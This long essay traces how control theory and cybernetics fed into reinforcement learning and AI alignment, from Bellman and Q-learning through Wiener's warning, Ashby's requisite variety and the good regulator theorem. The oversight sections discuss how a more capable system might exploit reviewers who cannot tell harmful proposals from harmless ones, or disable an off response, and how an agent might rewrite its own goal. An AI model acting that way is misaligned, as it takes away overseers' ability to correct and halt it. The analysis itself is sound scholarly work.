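This is the same 1940s regulator, which subtracts k times a fresh measurement of the error. It is stable for any gain k between 0 and 2, and Bellman's equation gives the gain with the lowest total cost, about 0.618. For an initial error of 10, the total cost is 161.8 at that gain, 166.7 at a gain of 0.5, and 200 at a gain of 1, which removes the error in one step. A gain of 1.5 also settles, but its total cost is 433.3.

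### Learning the rule from samples

The calculation needs the equation x + u. In the 1980s Christopher Watkins, then writing a doctoral thesis in Cambridge's psychology department, wondered how an animal could manage without it. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls reading a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus on how to compute the best policy for a Markov decision process, where the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that these probabilities were known, and their methods did not look like learning to Watkins. He imagined a small animal inside the process that sees one state at a time and has to discover what each action does by trying it. He was recalling this long afterwards, but his 1989 thesis does contain the answer.

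Q-learning solved this by learning a function Q(x, u), which in the example is the total cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterward. A learner that knows Q can choose the action with the lowest value without needing the equation.

Suppose a learner tries three pushes, u, from state x = 1. A push of 0 costs 1 and leads to state 1, a push of 1 costs 2 and leads to state 2, and a push of −1 costs 2 and leads to state 0. The learner assumes that Q has the form a·x² + b·xu + c·u², with a, b and c unknown. For each push, it adds the cost of the push to its current estimate of the cost from the resulting state. It fits a, b and c to the three totals, finds the action with the lowest estimated cost, and repeats the process with the improved estimate.

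| Round | Totals for pushes of 0, 1 and −1 | Best action | Estimated cost from x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1·x² |
| 2 | 2, 6, 2 | −0.5x | 1.5x² |
| 3 | 2.5, 8, 2 | −0.6x | 1.6x² |
| 4 | 2.6, 8.4, 2 | −0.615x | 1.615x² |
| Limit | 2.618, 8.472, 2 | −0.618x | 1.618x² |

In round 2, for example, the push of 1 cost 2 and led to state 2, where the round 1 estimate is 2² = 4, so its total is 6. The totals 2, 6 and 2 give a = b = c = 2, so the formula is 2x² + 2xu + 2u², which is lowest at u = −0.5x. By round 4 the learner's rule is within half a per cent of Bellman's, using three observations.

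The example is easy because nothing is random and the learner knows the form of Q. Watkins's own procedure assumes neither. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and changes one entry after each experience. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, give the update in terms of reward:

new Q(x, a) = Q(x, a) + β·[r + γ·max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)]

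Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in x′. The discount γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in brackets is an error, the difference between the old estimate and one that uses one more observed step. β sets how much of the error to correct, and Sutton and colleagues call it a gain, as a control engineer would.

Watkins showed that the estimates converge to the true Q if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and β shrinks at a suitable rate. Sutton and colleagues consider the first requirement weak, since any method that solved the problem would have to meet it. The example supports their point. A learner that always pushed by −0.5x could never separate a, b and c, because xu and u² would both be fixed multiples of x². But an engineer running a chemical plant would not consider this requirement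 weak, because some actions might wreck the plant.

Convergence was also known only for a narrow class of systems. Bradtke noted soon after the proof appeared that there were few such results, all for systems with a finite number of states. They did not cover even the small example above, in which x can be any number.

### Samuel and Widrow

Bellman and Newell both worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, so distance does not explain the separation. Sutton and Barto describe two main threads in the history of reinforcement learning, trial-and-error learning and optimal control. According to *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)*, the two developed mostly independently until the late 1980s, with some connection through a smaller third thread about temporal-difference methods. These methods correct a prediction using a later prediction, without waiting for the final result.

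Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, is the earliest known example. Its error signal, Delta, was the difference between a direct evaluation of a position and one from looking ahead. Bellman's equation requires the two to be equal when the values are right, so Samuel was reducing the error in something very like Bellman's equation, for a game with far too many positions to solve exactly.

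Bernard Widrow, who visited the Dartmouth workshop, is a more direct link with engineering. In 1960 he and his student Marcian Hoff published a learning rule for a single unit that adds up weighted inputs:

new w = w + η·(d − s)·x

Here x is an input, w its weight, d the right answer, s the weighted sum, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Rosenblatt's perceptron compares the right answer with the unit's final yes or no, so it makes no correction when the unit is right, however narrowly. Widrow and Hoff compared the right answer with the sum itself, so the error has a size as well as a direction.

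With one input x and a learning rate η, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − η·x². If η is 0.5 and the input is 1, the error halves each time. If the input is 2, the error changes sign at each step but stays the same size, and if the input is 3, its size grows by a factor of 3.5 at each step. The learning rate therefore works like the gain of a regulator, and setting it too high makes learning unstable in the same way. Varshney notes that Widrow's algorithms became central to adaptive filtering, which engineers use for tasks such as removing echoes from telephone lines.

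### Flight paths and backpropagation

Widrow and Hoff's rule adjusts one layer of weights. Backpropagation, the method behind almost all present-day neural networks, works out how each weight in a network of many layers affects the final error. Aerospace engineers were doing the same calculation for flight paths by the early 1960s. Henry Kelley published a version in 1960 and Arthur Bryson another in 1961. Stuart Dreyfus derived it more simply in 1962, the year of his book with Bellman. (He later wrote the 1988 article on the perceptron's defeat with his brother Hubert.)

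The system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) can illustrate this too. Allow only two pushes from a start of 10, and charge for the final position as well:

cost = x(0)² + u(0)² + x(1)² + u(1)² + x(2)²

With no pushes as a first guess, the system stays at 10 and the cost is 300. Working backwards from the final position shows how to improve the guess. A small increase in the final position raises the cost at a rate of 2 × 10 = 20. The second push changes only that position, so its rate is also 20. The first push changes both later positions, so its rate is 20 + 20 = 40. Changing each push by a tenth of its rate, in the opposite direction, gives pushes of −4 and −2. The positions become 10, 6 and 4, and the cost falls to 172. The lowest possible cost is 160.

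A single backward pass gave the rates for both pushes, and would do the same for a thousand pushes. Replacing the time steps with layers and the pushes with weights gives backpropagation. The control literature therefore contained a solution to Minsky's credit-assignment problem, at least for layered networks, before he and Papert published *Perceptrons*.

Control theorists have a good claim to have developed backpropagation first, but it is less clear that neural network researchers got it from them. Paul Werbos, who proposed the method for networks in his 1974 thesis, knew dynamic programming, and in 1977 he suggested learning methods that would approximate it. But David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular in 1986 without tracing it to work on flight paths. The papers Varshney cites for the connections between control theory and backpropagation are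 later, from 1990 and 1993.

### From a balanced pole to a control conference

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a learning system that balances a pole hinged to a moving cart. The system pushes the cart left or right, and the only signal it gets is one of failure, when the pole falls too far or the cart reaches the end of its track. A control engineer with the equations of motion could calculate a rule for this quickly. Barto and colleagues wanted a system that could do without the equations. (Their paper came out in a journal called IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics, so the old name was still in use among engineers.)

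The system has two parts, an actor that chooses the pushes and a critic that predicts how soon failure will come. If the critic predicts a later failure after a push than it did before, the actor treats the change as a reward. This resembles the machine with learned rewards that Minsky considered in 1961.

Selfridge was a link to the 1950s and the Dartmouth workshop. In 1985 he published a paper with Sutton and Barto on training robots. Sutton and colleagues thanked him again when they presented their case to control engineers at the American Control Conference in Boston in June 1991.

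Sutton and colleagues divided control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the designer knows the path the system should follow, and stability is the main concern. In optimal control, the designer has only an objective. For example, the designer of a walking robot may be unable to specify the right path for each limb in advance, but can give it the objective of moving forward, keeping its balance and avoiding damage.

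An engineer without a good model of the system needs an adaptive method, one that adjusts as data come in. Nearly all adaptive methods at the time were for tracking. The few for optimal control were mostly indirect, which means that they estimated a model from the data and recomputed the best controls from it at every step. That takes a great deal of computing if the system is nonlinear. A direct method improves the control rule without building a model, and Q-learning is direct, which is how the paper got its title. (A model can still help. Sutton's Dyna system learned from real experience and also from experience that it generated with a model of its own.)

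Sutton and colleagues are cautious about how far the two fields had come together. They end the paper by saying that such methods help to combine insights from animal learning and AI, "and perhaps" from optimal control theory. They also give an example of overlapping work in the separate fields. In 1989, the year of Watkins's thesis, A. Jalali and M. Ferguson presented a method closely related to his at the Conference on Decision and Control. It needed an explicit model, so it was not the same algorithm, but Sutton and colleagues say that reinforcement learning researchers had developed their own method independently.

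Some control theorists took up reinforcement learning quickly. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis published a book on it in 1996, calling it "neuro-dynamic programming". Bertsekas's later overview in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* treats the two terms as names for the same methods. It also relates some of these methods to model predictive control, in which a controller, such as one running a chemical plant, repeatedly plans a short way ahead. By then students could learn the subject through either control theory or AI, though probably from different textbooks.

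### Did Wiener's programme win?

In a 2018 essay, Michael Jordan, a statistician and machine learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote that McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" to distinguish his work, which had ties to logic, from Wiener's. Wiener's programme had ties to operations research, statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory. Jordan claimed that, in a reversal, Wiener's programme now dominates under the name McCarthy chose.

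This is largely right about methods. Neural networks have replaced symbolic programs like Newell and Simon's as the leading systems. They hold what they have learned in continuous weights, which they adjust to reduce an error. Varshney shows how late the change came by counting accepted papers with "neural" in the title at the main American AI conference. There were none in 2013, 7 in 2015 and 92 in 2018. He became an AI researcher at the end of 2017 because IBM reorganised its research division, though his work stayed the same.

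Jordan, however, gives Wiener too much credit for the programme. Operations research and statistics had other founders, and control theory was older than cybernetics. Reinforcement learning also owes much to the psychology of animal learning and to Samuel, who was at Dartmouth with McCarthy. Some of McCarthy's aims have outlasted his methods. In 1958 he wanted a program that a person could improve just by telling it something, and people now instruct language models in ordinary sentences, although those models do not work by logical deduction.

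Sutton and Barto would probably resist the label as well. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, they reject homeostasis, or keeping things as they are, as a model of intelligence. They think intelligence is about improving and maximising, and Barto recalls Minsky's remark that homeostatic systems are very good at doing nothing. In the terms of the 1991 paper, they took up optimal control and left aside regulation, which is what Ashby's homeostat and the thermostat do.

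Recent research on feedback also casts doubt on the claim that Wiener's programme was dominant when Jordan wrote. Rodemann and Bailie (2025) describe a revival of Wiener's ideas about stability and feedback in machine learning. Their main example is performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, as when an app forecasts a clear road and its users fill it. They trace this work to a 2020 paper, published two years after Jordan's essay. If feedback needed reviving, machine learning researchers had adopted the statistics and networks of cybernetics without much of its central subject, feedback.

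Rodemann and Bailie study learners that choose or label some of their own training data. In self-training, a model learns from examples that people have labelled, labels new ones itself, and then trains on those too, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. They prove a limit on how much worse such a model can do on new cases than on its training data. In one illustration, the model starts with 10,000 labelled examples and labels another 100. With 95 per cent confidence, its average loss (a measure of error) is at most 0.187 higher on new cases, and only 0.024 of that comes from the feedback. To keep the limit below 0.2, the model would have to stop after labelling 153 examples.

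A control engineer would ask for limits like these, but some of the theorems require a loss shaped like a single bowl, which Rodemann and Bailie say excludes neural networks with several layers. So part of the theory does not yet apply to the systems Jordan's claim is about.

Recht (2026) says in *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post he wrote alongside a graduate course on feedback and learning at Berkeley, that the two fields also still differ in temperament. AI researchers build first and patch faults later, whereas control theorists want the mathematics done before anyone builds an aeroplane. He agrees that the fields connect at optimal control, which he calls the foundation of reinforcement learning. But he thinks it is a poor foundation for either field, because nobody can solve the problems exactly beyond simple cases, so a program described as finding the optimum is really doing something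 else.

The main exception is the linear quadratic regulator, of which x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with cost x² + u² is about the simplest example. Its solution, u = −0.618x, also tolerates errors in the model. If the system responds to u g times as strongly as the designer believed, it is stable as long as 0.618g is between 0 and 2, so x still decays to zero even when the response is three times as strong as expected.

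That tolerance depends on measuring x exactly. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle studied regulators that estimate the state from noisy measurements, and asked what margins of error they guarantee. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." A control rule can be optimal for the model and still become unstable when the real system differs very slightly from the model. Control theorists responded with robust control, which accounts for possible model errors in the design. Recht calls it difficult and seldom taught.

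## Three cybernetic ideas in writing on AI alignment, 1956 to 2026

Three ideas from cybernetics bear directly on AI alignment: Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine, Ashby's law of requisite variety, and a theorem about regulators and models that Ashby proved with Roger Conant. Later authors have usually given credit for these ideas but have also changed them, sometimes a good deal.

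### Wiener's warning

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener gave this warning in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May.

His evidence was IBM's work on checkers. He wrote that a learning program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. The program set the weights of its strategy from the record of past games, so the programmer had not chosen the strategy and might not foresee it.

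Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He worried that a machine could finish its task long before anyone worked out how it was doing it, and that criticism would then come too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener put the point in terms of feedback, saying that a person who corrects a machine needs information as well as the power to act. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand up because they cannot feel what position their bodies are in. Similarly, an off switch does not help someone who learns too late that they should have used it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

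The article contains no mathematics, but the delayed loop from control theory makes the argument exact. Suppose an error grows by a share g at every step if nobody interferes, and a person subtracts k times the error as it stood d steps ago:

x(t+1) = (1 + g)·x(t) − k·x(t−d)

For a delay of one step, trying x(t) = rᵗ gives r² − (1 + g)r + k = 0, and the error dies away only if k is greater than g and less than 1. If g is 1 or more, no such k exists. For longer delays the condition is that g times d must be less than 1. A person can therefore hold an error that grows by 1 per cent a step with readings 50 steps old, since 0.01 × 50 is 0.5. If the machine runs ten times faster and the person does not, the readings are 500 steps old, the product is 5, and no choice of k will work. (A regulator that knows how the system behaves can do better, because it can calculate the present error from an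 old reading and its own corrections since.)

Wiener's famous sentence follows this argument and depends on it. It applies when we use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. Then, he wrote, people need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than a colourful imitation of it. He illustrated the danger with stories in which magic grants wishes too literally, and with a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country loses everything else it values.

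So Wiener left people with two options: getting the purpose right beforehand, or keeping enough understanding and time to correct the machine while it runs.

The half about purposes predates 1960. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, describes an article Wiener drafted for the New York Times in 1949, which the newspaper never printed. The draft already includes the genies and the prediction that machines will do what people ask for instead of what they should have asked for.

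### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose checkers program had been cited as evidence of the danger, published a refutation the same year. Pessimists Archive quotes its central claim that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

The reply that a machine has no wishes of its own is a fair answer to part of the article, because Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. He had also said that Samuel Butler's Victorian prophecy of machine rule was coming nearer.

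But the bottle factory has no wishes either. It does what its owner set it to do, and he is ruined because he gave it the wrong goal and found out six months late. Even if Samuel was right that everything a machine does follows from its program and its inputs, the people who wrote the program might still be unable to work out in time what it would do. Samuel had reason to know this, because he could not have predicted which moves his checkers program would use to beat him.

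Samuel had not changed his mind by March 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on a more hopeful paper of Wiener's from the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) called that paper level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer "for man's failings". In the same comments he credited computers with a million-fold advantage in speed over the brain, but he did not address the argument that Wiener had built on this advantage.

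With the phrase about man's failings, Samuel also conceded more to Wiener than he may have intended. If the danger is that machines carry out people's mistaken instructions quickly and thoroughly, the two men disagreed mostly about how bad the results could be.

### What later authors kept

Much of the warning's present use in AI alignment is due to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, opens with Wiener's sentence and names the difficulty the "value alignment problem". The paper's version of the sentence replaces the clause about speed, irrevocable action and missing data with an ellipsis, and has "interfere effectively" where the version in *Science* has "efficiently interfere".

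The same wording and the same cut appear in Russell's slides from a Future of Life Institute conference (2017) and in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021), which credits Wiener with a version of the problem it addresses. This suggests that the quotation passed from one author to the next, or that all of them took it from some other printing. Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) drop the condition altogether, leaving only the advice to be quite sure of the purpose, printed above King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks, likewise summarises Wiener's warning as one about purposes.

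These papers cite Wiener, so this is not a reinvention, but leaving out speed and delay changes his advice. In the original, speed and delay make a wrong purpose so dangerous. Without them, the warning applies to any powerful machine, however slow, and no longer points to the second remedy, which is to stay able to correct the machine.

Russell had good reason to stress the purpose, since he holds that AI and its neighbouring fields neglect it. In slides hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he lists control theory, economics, statistics and operations research as fields that assume someone else supplies the objective. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls this the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. A control engineer can calculate the best gain for a cost of x² + u², but the calculation doesn't show whether x² + u²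 was the right cost. An AI researcher who studied control theory thoroughly would therefore learn a great deal about delay but very little about whether an objective is the right one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the machine uncertain about its purpose. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. In their cooperative version, the person and the machine play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about the reward from what the person does, so the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the machine about it.

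In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. If the person does that here, and all values of θ seemed equally likely to the robot beforehand, the robot estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

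This is feedback that corrects the robot's understanding of the purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the problem from Wiener, but their method came from outside cybernetics. They relate it to inverse reinforcement learning, research on teaching, and the economics of employers and employees.

The method also leaves out Wiener's greatest worry, that a machine might act too fast for people to correct it. In the general game, the person and the robot both observe the situation and act at every step, so neither is faster. In the office example, the robot acts alone at the end, and any remaining error in its estimate of θ goes uncorrected.

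### Requisite variety

Ashby set out his law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the book he mentioned at Dartmouth in 1956. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number. The law limits how far a regulator with only a few responses can reduce the variety of outcomes.

The table below has six disturbances and two responses, A and B. Each letter inside it is an outcome. The regulator sees the disturbance and then picks a response.

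| Disturbance | Outcome if A | Outcome if B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | A, giving a |
| 2 | b | a | B, giving a |
| 3 | c | d | A, giving c |
| 4 | d | c | B, giving c |
| 5 | e | f | A, giving e |
| 6 | f | e | B, giving e |

A regulator that always chose A would leave all six outcomes possible. The choices in the last column leave only three (a, c and e). No other choices can leave fewer, because each outcome occurs only once in the column for A and once in the column for B. Each outcome can therefore result from at most two disturbances, so six disturbances need at least three outcomes. In general, with D disturbances and R responses, at least D/R outcomes remain. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, here log 6 − log 2 = log 3. The usual form of the law is therefore that the remaining variety is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that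 of the regulator.

Three is the best case. If response B led to six entirely new outcomes, having it would not reduce the number at all.

The proof requires that, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. This condition fails if we add a response C that turns the machine off whatever the disturbance. A regulator with only response C can reduce six possible outcomes to one.

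### Overseeing a more capable system

For several reasons, the law does not imply that overseers must fail to control an AI system that can do vastly more things than they can, although it may seem to.

Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects each action the system proposes. Whatever the proposal, rejecting it means that nothing happens. The law's condition therefore fails, and the law sets no lower limit on the outcomes. The reviewer can give the same answer to a million different bad proposals.

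The law also counts outcomes regardless of whether they are good. If a, c and e are all acceptable, the regulator in the table always succeeds with two responses. A thermostat with two responses can handle any number of draughts because the people in the room do not care about a tenth of a degree. An overseer who can act repeatedly also has more variety than the number of buttons suggests. Ten yes-or-no decisions in a row allow 1,024 different sequences, provided the system waits for each decision.

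Oversight can still be hard. The regulator in the table can always identify the disturbance it faces. If it could not distinguish 1 from 2, it would have to give both the same response, and outcomes a and b would both remain possible. Similarly, a reviewer's two buttons are enough only if the reviewer can tell a harmful proposal from a harmless one. The law does not measure how hard it is to tell them apart, which is where a more capable system would have its greatest advantage. It also does not cover a system that changes the table, for instance by preventing response C from turning the system off.

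Ashby's law of requisite variety limits an overseer who has to steer a system while it runs, if each remedy changes the result without cancelling the fault. With 1,000 distinguishable faults and ten such remedies, at least 100 different outcomes remain. Someone planning to rely on a short list of fixes could use this calculation to check the plan.

### Every good regulator

The third idea comes from 1970, when Ashby was at the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two correspond in structure. Designers had until then treated giving a regulator a model of the system as optional.

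If every capable AI system had to contain a model of its surroundings, alignment researchers could hope to find that model and read the system's predictions from it.

The proof measures success by entropy, a number that is low when the outcome is predictable and high when many outcomes are about equally likely. The six-disturbance table can illustrate the proof's two steps if we treat the disturbances as equally likely and let them stand for the states of the system.

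In the first step, suppose that a regulator facing state 1 chooses A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Outcome a then has a probability of 1/4, b has 1/12, and c and e have 1/3 each, so the entropy is about 1.86 bits. If the regulator always chooses A in state 1, outcomes a, c and e have 1/3 each, and the entropy falls to 1.58 bits. In general, whenever one state can lead to two outcomes, moving probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one lowers the entropy. The best regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state.

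In the second step, several responses may produce that same outcome in a given state. Switching among them doesn't change the outcome, so the simplest regulator uses only one response for each state. Its response is therefore a function of the state. In the table, that function is "A for odd numbers, B for even".

That function is the "model", which is less than most people would expect from the word. The rule for odd and even numbers does not show how the system works, what state comes next, or even which of the six states is present, since it reduces six states to two responses. If the regulator also has response C, which leads to the same outcome every time, the best and simplest regulator always chooses C. Its response is still a function of the state, but a constant one, so by this standard a brick that holds a door open is a model of the wind. Low entropy does not mean a good outcome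 either, since the entropy is also zero when a regulator causes the same disaster every time.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the main complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* in 2021. He wrote that Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning. In his reading, they proved that the best regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator need not do this internally, so a lookup table might give the same responses as a physicist.

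### Repairs

Wentworth's repair separates learning about the system from using that knowledge. The regulator first receives information and has to store whatever it may need in a memory, which should be as small as possible. It receives its task only afterwards, and then has to choose its action using only the memory and the task.

For example, suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and leaves a note to use in the evening. If they will use it only to decide whether to take an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, the note needs only one word. The answer is "yes" whether the reading implies a 40 per cent chance or an 80 per cent chance. If they may also have to decide on a bet that is worth taking only above 60 per cent, the note has to distinguish those two readings. If they could face a decision with any threshold, the note must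 give the chance of rain itself.

Wentworth assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough that every difference in what the regulator knows matters in at least one of them. The smallest sufficient memory must then hold the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the information received. Here "model" is much closer to its ordinary meaning. A thermostat has only one task, so the result does not apply to it. An assistant that has to answer unforeseen questions about what it has read is nearer to Wentworth's case. But the theorem covers only regulators that are optimal and waste no memory, and no real AI system meets either condition. It also does not specify how the probabilities are stored, so it does not help anyone find them in a neural network.

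Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, instead changed what it means to have a model. They started from artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave like living things. Researchers in that field have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. The 2025 theorem holds that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model, so these machines are no longer counterexamples to the claim that a regulator needs a model.

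The drawback is that the model now depends partly on the observer's interpretation. Von Foerster would have approved, but this may not satisfy an engineer who wants to know what an AI system will do next. Because any successful regulator can be interpreted this way, the interpretation cannot distinguish a system that plans from one that only reacts.

Both papers name Conant and Ashby and keep the slogan's general idea, but neither proves the slogan in the form people usually quote. Even a doorstop satisfies the 1970 theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable AI system must contain a model of the world.

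### Agent cybernetics

In May 2026 a paper proposed to bring back much more of cybernetics at once. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, are concerned with agents built on large language models, which run for thousands of steps, use software tools and revise their own plans. Engineers have put such agents together by trial and error, they argue, and cybernetics is the missing science. (The title adapts Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*.)

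They match six classical ideas with six principles for agents, and recommend practices for each:

| Classical idea | Principle for agents | One recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Closed-loop feedback | After a failed test, make the agent diagnose the failure before it edits again |
| Requisite variety | Enough tools and enough internal detail | Arrange actions in levels, from single clicks to whole procedures |
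| Homeostasis | Keeping to the goal | Repeat the original task to the agent every 20 to 50 steps |
| The black box | Treating prior knowledge as a hypothesis | Try harmless read-only commands first |
| Second-order cybernetics | Monitoring one's own reasoning | Watch the agent's recent actions for repetition |
| Channel capacity | Keeping the context short | Replace old material with summaries |

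Much of the table renames existing practices. Programmers ran tests after every change before anyone called the code a "plant" and the test result a feedback signal. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that cybernetics explains why the practices work, and that arranging them in a system exposes gaps. That is a reasonable aim, but fitting an explanation to practices already known to work does not test the explanation.

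Wang and colleagues say that they derive their principles from the laws. At least some of the laws are formal results, but the step from law to principle is an analogy, and it can omit a law's conditions. Their version of requisite variety requires an agent's internal states and its possible actions each to have at least as much variety as its environment. No agent could meet this requirement, because its environment includes other computers as large as itself. Agents still succeed, as thermostats do, because most differences in the environment do not matter to the task. Wang and colleagues partly concede this when they advise agents to work in a "compressed, task-relevant subspace".

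Wang and colleagues changed Ashby's homeostat more than they acknowledge. The homeostat rewired itself to keep its needles within fixed limits. In the version for agents, a slow outer loop revises the limits, which stand for the goal. This makes it a very different machine from Ashby's, because an agent that keeps failing at its task may reformulate the task. Wang and colleagues see the risk and ask for a justification against the original instructions, or for a person's approval.

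They do not cite Wiener's 1960 article, although one of their proposals addresses his argument. They would sort an agent's commands into those that only read, those that someone can reverse, and those that destroy something. A destructive command, such as deleting a database, would need a person's approval however confident the agent was. This removes the condition in Wiener's sentence, because the agent could not take an irrevocable action until a person, who is slower, had approved it. The proposal works only if the commands are sorted correctly and the person understands the request. They also discuss "world models" at length without mentioning Conant and Ashby.

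Wang and colleagues use cybernetic terms to describe a common alignment training method, in which people's ratings train a reward model and the reward model trains the agent. They call the reward model a second-order regulator and conclude that improving it is likely to be a better use of effort than enlarging the agent. This may be true, but it depends on how much effort each option takes and what results it produces, and calling the reward model a second-order regulator is not evidence about either.

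The paper reports no experiments. It describes its recommendations as falsifiable but leaves most of their thresholds as symbols without values. It says that agents in all three fields it considers (programming, operating computers and research) lack any monitoring of their own repetitive behaviour, but it does not survey existing agents to show this. In one place it says this monitoring is what current systems most consistently lack, and in another it says the same of goal revision.

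Someone could first test a repetition monitor by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, and counting how many tasks the agent finishes each way. This would take little work, since Wang and colleagues say that such a monitor needs only simple statistics on the agent's log of actions and no change to the model.

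## How well AI safety researchers know the feedback and control literatures

Wang and colleagues say that the engineers who build AI agents work by trial and error, without the theory of feedback. Others make a similar criticism of AI safety research. This could mean that safety researchers seldom cite work on feedback and control, that they don't know its concepts, such as gain, delay and stability, or that they know the concepts but never use the methods, for example to calculate when a loop becomes unstable.

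### What surveys of the field have measured

No published survey seems to have measured how often AI safety papers cite control theory or cybernetics. Quantitative studies of the AI safety literature have mostly measured how fast it is growing and what topics it covers.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research rose significantly from 2015. They judged that most technical problems were still open and that research on concrete policies was severely lacking. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016. It also ranks the words in titles and abstracts by a score that favours frequent and distinctive words. Such a ranking could show that "feedback" is common in AI safety, but not whether the word came from control engineering or from "human feedback", the ratings people give to a model's answers.

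*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps which researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. It excludes anyone with only one paper, which leaves 4,564 authors, or 22 per cent of about 20,700. The study uses co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of who has influenced whom. That is a fair objection to the citation count below, but co-authorship would be a worse measure here because Wiener and Ashby are dead and current researchers can't write papers with them.

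### A count of references

A small count covers the reference lists of three documents that set out what AI safety researchers should work on. A reader can repeat the count in an afternoon.

The oldest is the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which MIRI announced in December 2014 and later retitled "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). It describes mathematical problems that MIRI wanted researchers to solve before anyone built a machine much more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents in the machine learning systems of the time, with a cleaning robot as its running example. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revises and extends the 2016 list of problems.

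A work counts as control theory if it appeared in a journal or at a conference on automatic control, or if its main subject is a method from control theory. It counts as cybernetics if it uses that name for its subject, or if it is about feedback or regulation and one of the founders of cybernetics wrote it.

The word "control" alone does not show that researchers know control theory, and none of the following examples counts as evidence that they do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways, an aim that someone could pursue without any control theory. Amodei and colleagues cite a blog called "AI Control" and a paper on "human-level control" of video games. They and MIRI also cite Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which is about prediction but appeared in a journal called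 *Information and Control*.

| Document | References | Control theory | Borderline | Cybernetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 210 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 436 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

So 1.4 per cent of the references are to control theory, or 3 per cent with every borderline case included.

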